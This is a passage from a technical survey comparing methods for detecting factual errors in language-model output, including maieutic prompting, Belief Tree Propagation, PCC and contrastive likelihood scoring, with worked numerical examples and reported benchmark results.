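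FELM and FactCheckGPT largely avoid this problem because people labelled the statements and searched for evidence themselves, but their labels have other weaknesses. FELM counts an "irrelevant" reply as an error even when it contains nothing false. For example, when a user asked for online Python courses, ChatGPT recommended a book. The book exists, but the annotators marked the sentence as an error, so a method that correctly judged the sentence true would be scored as wrong. This example comes from FELM's recommendation part, and the problem may be rarer in the science part, especially after filtering.

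Human experts also disagree. Before discussion, FELM's two annotators gave different labels to 12.3% of the science sentences, almost as many as the 14.8% that ended up marked wrong. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators, who labeled short factual answers, agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 out of 1. Every such dataset probably contains some incorrect final labels, and when few statements are wrong, even a few incorrect labels can noticeably change F1.

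Bad labels are still unlikely to explain maieutic prompting's weak result. Every method was scored against the same labels, and prior confidence matched them much better. Label errors could explain the result only if they fell mainly on statements where the two methods differ and consistently favoured prior confidence.

### No other test on factual claims

No one else appears to have tested maieutic prompting on FEVER, SciFact, TruthfulQA or any similar dataset. FEVER has claims people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia, SciFact has scientific claims to be checked against research papers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

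*An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task* (2023), which used FEVER, is the closest study to a direct test. One of its prompts has ChatGPT write five further prompts about a claim, answer them, and label each one as supporting the claim, refuting it or leaving it open. As in maieutic prompting, the model judges material it generated itself. But the procedure doesn't generate reasons on both sides, test them against their negations or look for the most consistent set of verdicts, so its results don't test maieutic prompting itself.

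Testing on FEVER would also require changing the method, because maieutic prompting always answers True or False, and FEVER has a third label, "not enough information", for claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. TruthfulQA would be easier to adapt. It might also be more revealing, because a model that repeats a popular misconception may do so quite consistently.

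## Why a consistent set of explanations can still be false

The solver in maieutic prompting looks for the verdicts that leave the least contradiction, but false sentences can be consistent with each other, so consistency can't guarantee a true verdict. This alone doesn't explain why the method did so poorly on ChatGPT's mistakes. Jung and colleagues tested the method on commonsense statements with its parts removed one at a time, but nobody has done the same on factual claims. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from measurements of other methods and models.

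### A wrong date of death

Suppose the claim is that a chemist called Anna Berg died in 1951. She and the numbers that follow are invented, and the true year is 1957. The model writes a false reason for answering True, "Her obituary appeared in 1951", and a true reason for answering False, "She published a new experiment in 1955".

The model gives True a probability of 0.80 for the obituary sentence and 0.20 for its negation, so the belief weight is 0.6. For the sentence about the experiment, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the weight is 0.2. Both sentences pass the integrity test, so the tree stops growing. If each link also has a weight of 0.6, the best total for each verdict is:

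- died in 1951 (obituary true, experiment false): 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8;
- did not die in 1951 (obituary false, experiment true): 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4.

The solver returns True. Its chosen set contains no contradiction, because a chemist who died in 1951 would have had an obituary that year and run no experiments in 1955. The solver worked correctly, and the error came from the belief weights. Better links would not fix this. Even if an NLI model found both relations and gave each a weight of 1, True would still lead, 2.6 to 2.2.

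Hou and colleagues describe a real case in which GPT-3.5 gave high confidence to a false date of death in a generated biography of the historian Adiele Afigbo. When they had the model produce alternatives, it gave three other dates. Asked about each one directly, it gave confidences of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.88, although at most one of these dates can be right.

This is a single example, but the same researchers also measured GPT-3.5's confidence on about half of the WikiBio biographies. It was 0.9 or higher for 65% of the true statements and 32% of the false ones, so confidence that high only about doubles the odds that a statement is true.

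So GPT-3.5 is often confidently wrong about such facts. This probably limits maieutic prompting, which has no other source of knowledge. But prior confidence comes from the same model with the same gaps, and it caught more than twice as many false statements. Missing knowledge can explain why both methods miss errors but not why maieutic prompting misses more, so part of the cause must be its lack of an adjustable cut-off or what the tree adds.

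### Reasons and corrected alternatives

Hou and colleagues' method also builds a tree of related statements. It can split a statement into parts, write reasons for or against it, or write corrected versions of it. To correct a statement, the model first turns it into a question, such as "When did Anna Berg die?" It then answers the question five times with random sampling, without seeing the original statement, and rewrites the statement to fit each answer.

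The researchers ran the method on FELM-Science with only one kind of statement at a time, using GPT-3.5.

| Statements in the tree | AUROC (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (prior confidence) | 75.5 | 42.1 |
| Parts of the statement only | 67.9 | 43.3 |
| Reasons only | 70.2 | 40.4 |
| Corrected versions only | 77.4 | 53.0 |
| All three | 79.1 | 56.5 |

Reasons alone gave a worse ranking than a direct question, while corrected versions gave a slightly better one. With roughly 100 false sentences in the data, each AUROC has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 1.9-point lead of corrections over prior confidence could easily be chance. The 7.2-point gap between corrections and reasons is less likely to be chance, especially since the F1 scores differ in the same direction.

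A plausible reason for the gap is that the prompt to explain why Anna Berg died in 1951 contains the disputed year, so the model only has to write something that fits it. Nothing in the open question suggests 1951, so a model that hasn't learned the year will tend to produce several different ones, each of which contradicts the claim.

The experiment is an imperfect test of maieutic prompting, however, because it collects reasons for only one side. The program first has the model judge the statement, then collects only supporting reasons if the model judged it true, or only objections if it judged it false. A false claim that the model judges true therefore gets no objections. Maieutic prompting would also have asked the model to complete "False, because", so its explanations may well be more useful than these.

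Two technical details also put reasons at a disadvantage. The method sorts the model's confidence into five bands before using it, which loses some of the ranking, so even a tree with no added statements could score below prior confidence. The researchers also tuned a separate setting for corrected versions, using biographies with known labels, because it improved performance. The experiment shows that one-sided reasons did little good in this system, but the inference that two-sided reasons would also do little good is not very secure.

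Even true reasons can lead to the wrong verdict. Hou and colleagues report a failure on the claim that adoption of Linux is limited compared with Windows and macOS. The model wrote two sensible reasons why Linux is widely used, and these pushed the verdict towards False. The claim is fair for personal computers but wrong for cloud servers, so the reasons and the label could both be correct. Commonsense benchmarks are known to contain vague claims like this, and datasets of facts evidently contain them too.

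### Explanations help mainly with calculation

Written reasons may help little with factual questions, whichever method uses them. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, taken from 110 papers at three 2024 conferences. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as following a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

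Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The gain from writing out steps reached 66.9 points on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, but commonsense datasets showed little or none. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. They conclude that writing out steps mainly helps a model carry out a computation and keep track of it, which remembering when someone died doesn't involve.

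StrategyQA, whose questions do need several steps, was one of the exceptions, with a significant gain for 10 of the 14 models.

These findings don't apply directly to maieutic prompting, because Sprague and colleagues left out methods that call the model several times, and in the literature they reviewed, tasks about encyclopedic knowledge usually came with a text to read. More importantly, they found no benefit for common sense either. If explanations help with neither common sense nor facts, they can't explain why maieutic prompting did well on common sense and badly on facts. The old GPT-3 model may have gained more from explanations than later models do, on any material.

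Hou and colleagues' results for chain-of-thought prompting are more relevant here. They sampled 20 chains for each statement, which presumably gave them a graded score, and they report an AUROC of 56.3% on FELM-Science, compared with 50% for guessing and 75.5% for GPT-3.5's prior confidence. On FactCheckGPT, chain-of-thought prompting reached 66.5% and prior confidence 76.0%. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so the lack of one can't be the main reason for the weak F1 of chain-of-thought prompting on the science statements. GPT-3.5 seems to have become worse at telling true from false when it reasoned first, and the researchers noticed that it labeled most statements true.

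Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern on the science statements, where the chains scored 61.6% and the direct question 76.1%. On FactCheckGPT, the chains did about as well as the direct question (72.5% against 71.9%). It is uncertain how far this applies to maieutic prompting, because its belief weight compares each sentence with its negation, which should partly cancel a general leaning towards True.

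Reasoning looks more useful on difficult science questions, at least for older models. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, asking each question 25 times per condition. "Think step by step" raised the average scores of five ordinary models by 4.4% to 13.5% compared with an instruction to answer directly, although the smallest gain was not significant. It also made some answers less stable. The share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 got right all 25 times fell by 17.2%.

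For three models with built-in reasoning, the change in average score ranged from a 3.3% loss to a 3.1% gain. Such models already work through reasons before they answer, so prompting them for more adds less. A tree of explanations would probably also add less, but nobody has tested that.

### When nearly every explanation passes

The integrity test depends on models contradicting themselves when someone negates a sentence. Cheng and colleagues cite an example from Llama-2-70B, a large open model from 2023. It answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism, and also when asked whether it is not one. How often this happens varies greatly with the model and the information in the prompt.

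In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-checking*, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) measured how often models give opposite answers to a fact and its negation. They took the facts from the database Freebase and included related facts from it in the prompt. Gemma-2B gave opposite answers in 66% of cases, Llama-2-7B in 76% and Llama-2-13B in 81%. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did so in 91%, and in 98% with a more detailed instruction. The researchers negated a fact by replacing an entity with a wrong one, such as the wrong capital for a country, so the test is not quite the same as adding "not".

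Without the related facts, Llama-2-7B was 3% consistent and 51% accurate. It gave nearly every fact and its false counterpart the same answer, so it was right about half the time. With the related facts, it was 77% consistent and 88% accurate. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a model that was consistent but inaccurate, much like the one in the Anna Berg example.

If a model failed 97% of the tests in maieutic prompting, the program would expand almost every explanation and then prune almost everything the model had written. A strong model would pass almost every test, so the program would expand and prune very little. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple logic questions and four rewordings of each, and tested GPT-5.4 and other models on them in April 2026. GPT-5.4 answered both the original question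 and its simple negation correctly in 98.6% of cases, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in 94.6%.

More complicated negations were harder. One set of 50 questions included rewordings that stacked three negations in front of a simple statement, such as "cats are mammals." GPT-5.4 answered all five versions correctly for 50% of these questions without its reasoning mode, and for 94% with reasoning set to high.

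Maieutic prompting needs only one negation per explanation, so the 50% figure is mostly irrelevant. Double negations can still arise, because an explanation written after "False, because" often already contains a "not", and the prefix "It is wrong to say that" adds a second negation. GPT-5.4 got 93.1% of double negations right.

These rates allow an estimate of how often the tree stops at its first level. If each of the six first-level explanations passes with a probability of 98.6%, independently of the others, all six pass for 0.986⁶ = 92% of statements, and the program generates no second level. At GPT-5.4-mini's rate of 94.6%, the tree would stop at the first level for 72% of statements, and at GPT-4o's basic rate of 91%, for 57%.

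The recursion would then add little, although it made the largest difference in the *Maieutic Prompting* experiments. Most statements would get six explanations and be judged by something close to a weighted vote. Accuracy wouldn't necessarily fall to what those experiments found at depth 1, because pruning would also remove fewer of a strong model's explanations. But generating a second level of explanations would require a different stopping rule.

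The estimate could be too high for difficult facts. Gu and Chen's questions come from templates and need almost no specialist knowledge, and a model may well contradict itself more often about a specialist subject such as econometrics than about everyday things. The estimate could also be too low, because their measure counts a pair only if both answers are correct, while the integrity test also passes an explanation when both answers are wrong.

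### Scattered and shared errors

There is a good argument that related statements can still correct a model, but it depends on whether the model's errors are scattered, so that a wrong judgment has mostly correct ones around it, or shared, so that the same misconception affects them all. Suppose a model judges each of five related statements correctly 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the model gets either all five right or all five wrong, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more statements doesn't help. Hou and colleagues base their method on the assumption that errors in the confidence scores are "sporadic".

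The large gains on CREAK suggest that GPT-3's errors about well-known people and places were mostly scattered. The model usually had the relevant knowledge, and some of its explanations contained it. Hou and colleagues' tree for the claim about water on Mount Everest is a scientific example. GPT-3.5 accepted the false claim, but it also accepted two reasons that contradicted part of it, which helped overturn the verdict.

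Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured something close to shared errors. They asked models science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. After a wrong answer, they asked the same question another 15 times with random sampling. If all 15 answers meant the same as the first, they classed the error as "self-consistent". Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

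Scaling up a model therefore seems to remove mainly the errors that a consistency check could have caught. But the study tests repeated answers to the same question. A model that always gives the same wrong year might still write an explanation that contradicts that year.

Tan and colleagues then tried to detect the two kinds of error in four models. A method that looks for disagreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 82% to 92% on varying errors and 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors were almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected those errors for their lack of disagreement. Asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 53% to 75%, compared with 67% to 85% on varying ones. This result is more informative, because direct questioning doesn't compare samples and so wasn't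 bound to fail on errors selected this way. The models evidently had more confidence in the errors that they repeated.

The proportion of scattered errors probably also depends on the subject. In Hou and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5, SelfCheckGPT, which looks for details that change between answers, beat prior confidence by 9.5 points of AUROC on biographies but only 1.9 on FELM-Science. On FactCheckGPT, it was 1.1 points behind. A model may invent a new birthplace each time but repeat the same misunderstanding of chemistry. This is only a guess, because the datasets also differ in other ways, including the share of false statements and the models that wrote the text.

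Different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a second model as it read the first model's answer. Combining this classifier with a similar one for the first model improved the detection of self-consistent errors for all four models. Maieutic prompting doesn't use a second language model to check whether the explanations are true.

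## Later methods that keep the idea and change the parts

Belief Tree Propagation (BTProp), which Hou and colleagues tested against maieutic prompting, changes which statements go into the tree, how the program links them and how it reaches a verdict. Two methods from 2026 each develop a smaller part of maieutic prompting. Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency (PCC) compares a model's reasons for opposite answers and searches the web when those reasons conflict. Contrastive Factual Evidence compares a claim's probability after a prompt that announces a true statement with its probability after one that announces a false statement.

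### Parts, reasons and corrected versions

In maieutic prompting, every new statement is a reason, whereas in BTProp the model first tries to split the statement into parts. For example, "Anna Berg was a chemist who died in 1951", about the same invented chemist, becomes one statement about her profession and one about the year she died. If there is nothing to split, the model returns a single statement, then uses a list of rules and examples to choose between writing reasons and writing corrected versions. The program repeats this process on the new statements until the tree is two levels deep. Hou and colleagues left out the splitting for FactCheckGPT because annotators had already reduced each claim to one fact.

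BTProp also drops the integrity test. A new statement stays in the tree if it has some logical relation to the one above it, even if the model contradicts itself about it. This avoids the queries about negations, but it also removes maieutic prompting's protection against a model that answers True to nearly everything. BTProp relies instead on a record of how trustworthy the model's confidence has been on labelled examples.

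An NLI model can miss the link between a reason and a statement, as in the Captain Kirk example. The link between a statement and its corrected version is easier to find, because the corrected version usually repeats the original with one value changed. Recognizing that "died in 1957" contradicts "died in 1951" takes no special knowledge.

### Four relations

An NLI model compares each reason or corrected version (the child) with the statement above it (the parent) in both directions, producing a label for each. The program maps the two labels to one of four relations, which determines how the child's truth depends on the parent's.

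| Relation | What the NLI model finds | If the parent is true, the child is | If the parent is false, the child is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Each entails the other | true | false |
| Entailment | Only the parent entails the child | true | true with probability 0.5 |
| Reverse entailment | Only the child entails the parent | true with probability 0.5 | false |
| Contradiction | A contradiction in either direction | false | true with probability 0.5 |

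If both labels are "neutral", the program discards the child. It doesn't need the NLI model for the parts of a split statement, because together they are equivalent to the parent. If the parent is true, all m parts are true. If the parent is false, at least one part is false, and the program assigns the same probability to each of the 2^m − 1 remaining combinations of true and false parts.

Maieutic prompting can relate any two sentences, and its solver can violate a relation if other constraints outweigh it. BTProp relates only parents and children, and its relations are strict, so if a parent is true, every child it entails must also be true. BTProp represents uncertainty only through the model's confidence scores.

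### Confidence as a noisy signal

BTProp replaces the belief weights and the MAX-SAT solver with a hidden Markov tree. Each statement u has a hidden truth value, Z_u, and a confidence score, S_u, which the program gets by asking the model directly. The score is a noisy signal of the truth value. The emission probabilities, p(S_u | Z_u), describe this noise by giving the chance of a score in a given range when the statement is true and when it is false.

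Hou and colleagues estimated them from the first 120 WikiBio biographies, which have human labels. The last column of the table adds what each score alone implies if true and false statements are equally common.

| Confidence score | Probability if the statement is true | Probability if it is false | Resulting chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
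| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 or higher | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

(In one sentence of the paper, the 0.65 belongs to false statements. That is a slip, since the paper's own table gives it for true ones.)

GPT-3.5 gave scores around 0.8 more often to false biographical statements than to true ones, so a score of 0.8 is mild evidence against a statement. Maieutic prompting uses the model's probabilities without correcting them, so it would normally count such a score in the statement's favour.

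This correction requires labelled data, whereas maieutic prompting needs only six solved examples. The researchers also applied the figures from biographies to science and general knowledge, where the model's confidence may be more or less reliable than it is for biographies.

### Working through the recursion

The program starts at the bottom of the tree and works up. For each statement u it calculates β(z, u), the probability of all the confidence scores at u and below it if u has truth value z:

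β(z, u) = p(S_u | Z_u = z) × Σ p(Z_children | Z_u = z) × Π β(Z_v, v).

The sum runs over every combination of truth values for the children, and the product runs over the children v. A leaf has no children, so its β is just its emission probability. At the top, with equal prior chances of true and false, the probability that the original statement is true is

β(True, 0) / [β(True, 0) + β(False, 0)].

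Suppose the model gives "Anna Berg died in 1951" a confidence of 0.95. The emission probabilities are 0.65 and 0.32, so without any children the statement has a 0.67 chance of being true. The model then writes a corrected version with a different year, which contradicts the original. The program gives corrected versions emission probabilities of 0.8 if true and 0.2 if false. It doesn't measure the model's confidence in them, since the model has just produced them as its own answers.

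If the original is true, the correction must be false, which contributes a factor of 0.2. If the original is false, the correction is equally likely to be true or false, which contributes a factor of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Each further contradicting correction contributes the same two factors.

| Contradicting corrections | β(True, 0) | β(False, 0) | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
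| 0 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 | 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Three corrections therefore overturn a confident answer. This is roughly what happened with Adiele Afigbo's date of death, for which GPT-3.5 produced three corrections. BTProp can reject a false date even if none of the corrections is right, because they only have to disagree with the original.

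Two choices explain much of the drop to 0.12. The first is the special setting of 0.8 and 0.2. With the ordinary values for a confident answer, 0.65 and 0.32, three corrections would lower the probability only to 0.37. The second is that the program treats the corrections as independent given whether the original is true, although Anna Berg can't have died in three different years. If instead at most one correction can be right and, when the original is false, "none of them" is as likely as each of the three, the probability is 0.38, not much below the 0.45 from a single correction.

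The independence assumption is logically wrong, but it may help in practice because it exaggerates the drop in the odds of truth when sampled answers disagree. A model that gives three different years probably doesn't know the year. SelfCheckGPT also relies on disagreement between sampled answers. If a sampled answer repeats the original year, the corrected version is equivalent to the original and multiplies its odds of truth by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A sampled answer that contradicts the original year multiplies those odds by 0.4.

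Reasons have less influence. A reason that the model accepts with a score of at least 0.9 multiplies the odds by 1.5 if it entails the statement and by 0.66 if it contradicts the statement. Maieutic prompting ignores rejected reasons, but here a reason that entails the statement and scores below 0.2 multiplies the odds by 0.7.

Results can look odd when a statement has parts. Suppose the model gives "Anna Berg was a chemist who died in 1951" and both of its parts a confidence of 0.95, and then writes three contradicting years for the second part. The calculation for the whole sentence is:

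- if it is true: 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.0052 = 0.0022;
- if it is false: 0.32 × (0.65 × 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.0052 + 0.32 × 0.04) / 3 = 0.0043.

The program gives the longer sentence a 0.34 chance of being true. That is too high, because the claim about the year got 0.12 when judged alone, and adding a second claim can't make a sentence more likely to be true. The longer sentence looks safer because it starts with its own prior of 0.5 and its own high confidence score. As a result, a ranking from most to least suspect places sentences with one error among several claims too low.

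The equal prior also means that the output isn't a usable probability for most collections of text. In FELM-Science, about 85% of the sentences are true, and with that prior, the 0.12 in the example becomes 0.43. Changing the prior multiplies every statement's odds by the same number, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

### How well it ranked statements, and what it cost

The table gives the AUROC figures that Hou and colleagues report, in percent. Maieutic prompting has none, because it returns only a verdict.

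| Dataset and model | Prior confidence | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| FELM-Science, GPT-3.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| FELM-Science, Llama-3-8B | 76.1 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| FactCheckGPT, GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| FactCheckGPT, Llama-3-8B | 71.9 | 72.5 | 73.9 |
| WikiBio, GPT-3.5 | 73.1 | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| WikiBio, Llama-3-8B | 71.0 | 77.0 | 74.0 |

The researchers report an improvement of 3% to 9% over the best earlier methods across AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. On AUROC alone, BTProp leads by 0 to 3.4 points on the two datasets where it did best, and much of that lead could be chance because the data contain so few false statements. The clearest gain is in the precision-recall area on FELM-Science with GPT-3.5, where BTProp scored 52.3% and SelfCheckGPT 45.7%. This measure gives more weight to the statements a method ranks as most suspect.

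On the biographies, SelfCheckGPT ranked statements better than BTProp with both models, even though BTProp's emission probabilities came from other biographies in the same collection. With GPT-3.5, BTProp had a slightly higher F1, 87.6% to SelfCheckGPT's 86.6%, but calling every sentence false scores about 84%.

BTProp's F1 was also far above maieutic prompting's on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. But BTProp had different statements in its tree, labelled data for its settings and an adjustable cut-off, so the result doesn't show that probabilistic inference is better than MAX-SAT. Nobody has run the hidden Markov tree on a maieutic tree, or the MAX-SAT solver on BTProp's statements.

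Hou and colleagues acknowledge that building the tree is slower than using simpler methods. From their description, a single-fact statement needs about 14 calls for the first level of corrections: one for the confidence score, one to try to split the statement, one to choose a strategy, one to write the question, five to answer it and five to rewrite the statement. The smallest maieutic tree needs 18. SelfCheckGPT draws 20 new answers, but it can draw them all at once, whereas BTProp has to finish each step before starting the next.

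The researchers also varied the number of samples in SelfCheckGPT and chain-of-thought prompting. Both improved at first and then levelled off, so giving them as much time as BTProp would probably not have closed the gap on these datasets.

### Treating a clash of reasons as a signal to search

When maieutic prompting finds reasons both for and against a statement, it uses the model's own judgments to resolve the conflict. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, January 2026) instead uses the conflict to decide whether the model should judge the claim from memory.

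The first of PCC's two measures, certainty, is how much more probability the model gives one verdict than the other when asked directly. The program adds up the probabilities of all the next words that mean true, does the same for false, and takes the difference between the totals. But if the two most probable words mean the same verdict, the program sets certainty to 1, which can overstate it. For example, if "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, the difference is only 0.36, but the program records a certainty of 1.

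To measure consistency, the program has the model write K explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and K on the assumption that it is false. An NLI model then gives each pair of opposing explanations a probability of contradiction, in both directions. Consistency is

γ = 1 − (average probability of contradiction).

The two sets of explanations correspond closely to the first level of a maieutic tree, but PCC uses them differently. Maieutic prompting needs explanations that argue for each side. PCC gives a model a high score if it states the same facts whether it is told to assume that a claim is true or false. For example, a well-informed model would name Canberra as the capital of Australia even when told to assume that it is Sydney.

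Low contradiction can also mean that the explanations are too vague to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues illustrate weak consistency with two explanations. The first is that people often mistake Sydney for the capital, and the second is that Canberra is the capital, though Sydney is culturally important. The two are compatible, so the formula would give them a high score, not a low one.

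PCC compares each measure with a threshold, which the researchers chose by looking at the distribution of scores, and then takes one of four routes:

| Certainty | Consistency | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers from the model's memory, without a search |
| High | Low | Finds the explanations that contradict each other most and has the model write a web query to settle that point |
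| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing and searches for it |
| Low | Low | Starts a "deep search", in which the model repeatedly searches, reads and considers whether it has enough evidence |

In the Anna Berg example, PCC would look up the dates if the NLI model labelled the obituary and the later experiment as contradictory. But a language model with a firm misconception might generate explanations that support 1951 under both assumptions. Its answer would then be certain and consistent, so PCC would accept the error without searching.

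Wang and colleagues tested PCC on 187 expert-written scientific claims from SciFact, the part of FELM that requires world knowledge, and 190 claims from HoVER that each require combining four pieces of evidence from Wikipedia. They compared PCC with four fact-checkers that use web search, but not with maieutic prompting. Their FELM claims come from a different part of the collection than Hou and colleagues' science sentences, so the two sets of results can't be compared.

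With GPT-4o, PCC's F1 for false claims was 62% on SciFact, 68% on FELM and 76% on HoVER, compared with 58%, 65% and 68% for the best of the four other methods on each. The smaller differences are uncertain because the samples had fewer than 200 claims. With GPT-4o-mini, PCC was slightly behind the best other method on false claims in SciFact and FELM. The largest gain came with the older GPT-3.5 on FELM, where PCC's F1 for false claims was 66%, compared with 23% for FIRE, a system that searches when the model's stated confidence is low. FIRE probably searches too rarely when the model is overconfident.

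These scores depend on what the searches found, so they don't isolate the effect of comparing explanations. Calibration figures come closer to doing so. Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match accuracy, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

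In Wang and colleagues' detailed results, which cover five models and three datasets, consistency alone had the lowest error in 9 of the 15 settings and the combination of certainty and consistency in 5. This contradicts their statement that the combination had the lowest error in nearly all settings. Consistency was also better calibrated than certainty in 13 of the 15. This is the most encouraging result for the idea behind maieutic prompting, because the signal comes from making a model explain both answers to factual claims.

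This is still limited evidence, because the models were overconfident and any score that runs lower would reduce their calibration error, even if it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper does report that the combined score ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones better than the model's stated confidence did, except with GPT-4o on SciFact. The NLI model may have helped too, since its training data included the fact-checking dataset FEVER as well as the MNLI pairs used for the verifier in maieutic prompting.

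Contradictions also seem useful for choosing what to look up. For claims with high certainty and low consistency, a query built from the contradictory explanations gave a higher average F1 than deep search on all three datasets, by 8 points on SciFact, 12 on FELM and 2 on HoVER. For claims with low certainty and high consistency, the paper's table and text are inconsistent about SciFact and HoVER, so we can't tell which kind of search did better on those two datasets.

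### Comparing the likelihood of the statement itself

The consistency weight in maieutic prompting compares how probable an explanation is after "True, because" and after "False, because". Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, published in October, make the same kind of comparison for the claim itself and generate no explanations. One prompt reads "The following statement is factually true:" and the other replaces "true" with "false". The program puts the claim after each prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of its words. With q₁(y) for the probability of claim y after the "true" prompt and q₀(y) after the "false" prompt, the evidence is

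E(y) = log q₁(y) − log q₀(y).

A logistic function σ turns this into a confidence between 0 and 1:

σ(E(y) + α), where α = log(share of true claims / share of false claims).

If true and false claims are equally common, α is 0 and the confidence equals q₁ / (q₁ + q₀). This is the formula for the consistency weight, with the claim replacing the explanation and the two prompts replacing the two answers.

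Srey and colleagues also divide the evidence by the length of the claim and average it over five wordings of the prompts. The consistency weight can grow merely because an explanation is longer, and dividing by length prevents this. If every word is 10% more probable under one answer, an explanation of any length then gets a weight of 0.52. The division made almost no difference to the ranking in the experiments, perhaps because the claims were all short. It could matter more in a maieutic tree, where explanations vary widely in length.

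The argument for taking the difference is that some errors cancel. A model finds common words and familiar phrasing probable whether or not the sentence is true, and this raises both q₁ and q₀. The paper proves a bound for the case where the errors in the two log-probabilities have equal means, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, and where α is right:

calibration error ≤ s / (2√2) × √(1 − ρ).

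For s = 1, the bound is 0.35 if the errors are unrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. The experiments fit the idea, with an AUROC of 63.1% for the probability after the "true" prompt alone and 68.9% for the difference between the two probabilities. But the bound concerns only calibration, and a program that always reports 0.5 on a balanced dataset is perfectly calibrated even though it can't tell true claims from false ones.

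Srey and colleagues tested their method on 6,085 short statements about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts, each in eight languages. They used open models in 12 sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and one trained further to follow instructions. They compared their method with nine others, including the normalised probability of "True", which is nearly the same as prior confidence, but they did not include maieutic prompting.

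In English, the contrast had an AUROC of 77.8% and the direct question 74.4%. Averaged over all eight languages, the two were about equal, at 68.9% and 69.4%, but the contrast was much better calibrated, with an average error of 11.5 points against 20.6. Which method did better depended on the prompt format. With instruction-trained models in their usual chat format, the contrast scored 65.2% and the direct question 55.0%. Without the chat format, the contrast scored 67.8% and the direct question 75.1%.

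Scientific facts were among the easier topics. With a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, the contrast ranked German statements about them with an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 71.7% for statements about animals. For the same model and the same scientific facts in Hindi, the AUROC was only 62.7%. The score evidently depends on how well the model handles the wording as well as on the facts it has learned, and there is no reason to think the consistency weight avoids this problem.

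Training the model to give a Hindi claim the same evidence score as its English translation partly fixed the problem. This training needed no true-or-false labels for the Hindi claims, and it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average AUROC across the topics from 57.0% to 70.5%.

Good results are also easier to get on these statements than on ChatGPT's mistakes, because the statements are short, state one fact each and are not errors that a model made while answering a question. About half of them are false, and calibration gets worse when that share changes. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% but left α at 0, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. Setting α to match the actual share reduced the error to as little as 0.04, but someone checking a new collection of text usually doesn't know that share.

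## Consistency checks combined with retrieved evidence

Wang and colleagues' PCC method, which is built around a model's conflicting reasons, searches only when the model seems uncertain. Other systems always start from outside documents and apply the consistency check to the model's reading of them. The check then serves a different purpose, since the model only has to interpret a text that states the fact instead of recalling it.

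### Asking about a claim with a paper in view

A different group, Wang, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification*, describe a system of this kind called CIBER. It extends retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the results into the model's prompt. CIBER first finds papers whose text is close in meaning to the claim. It then takes one paper at a time and asks the model four questions:

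- whether the claim is true, based on the study;
- whether the study supports the claim (a paraphrase of the first question);
- whether the claim is false, based on the study;
- whether the study refutes the claim (a paraphrase of the third).

The program asks each question 10 times, because a model's answers vary, and sorts the replies into Support, Refute and Neutral. It swaps Support and Refute for the last two questions so that the labels mean the same thing for every question, then combines the answers into a verdict with a confidence score.

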